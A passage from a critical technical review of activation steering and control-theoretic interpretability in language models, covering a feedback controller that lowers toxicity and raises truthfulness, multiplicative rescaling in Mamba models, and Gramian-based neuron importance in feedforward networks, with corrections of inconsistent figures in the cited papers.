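Skifstad and colleagues compute the matrices K_k once, in advance. The bracketed term is the feedback. It measures how far the feature is from its target in the current text, so the push shrinks as the feature approaches the target. An ordinary steering vector applies the same push to every text, even a text that needs no correction.

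They compared this controller with several steering methods, including a simpler feedback controller that uses the same targets but no model of the layers. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations (lower is better) and a combined score for how truthful and informative the answers to misleading questions are (higher is better).

| Model | Toxic: unsteered | Simple feedback | Linear controller | Truthful: unsteered | Simple feedback | Linear controller |
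|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 48.6 | 58.3 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 46.2 | 63.0 | 63.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 53.2 | 61.5 | 76.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 55.3 | 78.5 | 84.7 |

The linear controller cut toxicity by a factor of 17 to 43 on these models. The paper's text gives a range of about 30 to over 50, but its table does not support that. The two feedback columns show that the linear model of the layers helps a lot in most rows, but for truthfulness in Llama-3-8B and toxicity in the largest Qwen model, feedback alone did nearly as well.

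The steering had side effects. Steering for truthfulness lowered the score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, from 78.8 to 71.7 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and from 82.8 to 75.4 in the 32-billion-parameter one. Steering Gemma-2-2B away from toxicity raised the perplexity of its text from 9.0 to 12.3.

Skifstad and colleagues also prove two bounds, one on how far the whole activation vector can stray from a reference path through the layers and one on how far the feature strength can stray from its target. Both depend on how strongly each layer curves away from its linear approximation, which they could only estimate from samples. They tested the first bound in ten runs, and it held. The second bound covers only the reading v_kᵀ z_k. They observed in experiments, but did not prove, that a certain reading makes the text less toxic.

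### Rescaling activations in Mamba

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) steer Mamba-type models by multiplying activations instead of adding a vector. Multiplying an activation by 5 is the same as adding four times its current value, so this is also an added input, but one that depends on the state. It only strengthens what is already there, so it cannot add anything in a direction where the activation is zero.

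In the 130-million-parameter Mamba, they looked for a layer that seemed to squeeze too much information through too few parameters, and chose layer 20. It has 768 of what they call activation subspaces. They kept the 668 that varied most across texts, then set each to zero in turn and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They multiplied the 435 that mattered most by 5 and another 155 by 2. They chose these factors using general text, without tuning them for any particular task.

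The reported average gain across seven models and six benchmarks is 8.27%. The intervention rescales 590 of the 768 subspaces (77%), so it is less targeted than the word "bottleneck" suggests. The reported numbers also conflict. For the small Mamba, the text gives an average gain of 23.3% but a largest gain of only 17.5%, on a test of following instructions, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. A separate table shows no gain on that same test, with 72.5% accuracy before and after. This table does show that the choice of target matters. Steering the neighbouring layers lowered accuracy to 69% and 59%, and steering randomly chosen subspaces in layer 20 lowered it to 67%.

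Mohan and colleagues trace much of the bottleneck in layer 20 to the constant term in the formula for the step size. This fits the earlier evidence from Yarden and colleagues, who had to raise the step size to repair failed recall in Mamba-2.

### Gramians for a network without time

Derivatives can also supply the matrices for a Gramian. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, does this for ordinary feedforward networks, in which each layer passes its result to the next and nothing carries over from one input to another. Moon stacks the activations of all the hidden neurons into one state. B contains their derivatives with respect to the network's input, and C contains the derivatives of the output with respect to each of them. As there is no time, A is set to zero. The sums for the two Gramians then stop after their first term:

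P = BBᵀ and Q = CᵀC

Moon then computes Hankel singular values from PQ in the usual way.

With A = 0 there are no decay rates and no lags, so the Gramians can't describe memory. Setting A to zero also makes Q miss neurons that affect the output. Moon's example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. The output depends on the first layer only through the second, so C has zeros for the first layer, and Q gives both of its neurons an observability of zero. Yet everything that reaches the output passes through them. With Moon's numbers, the derivatives of the output with respect to these two neurons, taken through the second layer, are 0.27 and −0.37.

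The combined ranking does not fix this. With a single input, the only eigenvector of PQ with a non-zero eigenvalue is B. Moon's importance score for a neuron is therefore proportional to the square of the neuron's entry in B, so it measures how strongly the input drives the neuron but not how the neuron affects the output. The one Hankel singular value, 0.288, is the size of the derivative of the output with respect to the input.

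In Moon's other example, which has six hidden neurons, moving the input to a region where the neurons respond weakly cut the largest Hankel singular value from 0.198 to 0.060, so such numbers apply only near the input where they were computed. Moon presents the method as a starting point and suggests extending it to networks with real dynamics. One way to do this could be to use the equation that Skifstad and colleagues use for steering. If each layer counts as a time step and its derivative matrix replaces A, the observability Gramian at the first layer includes the path through all the later layers.
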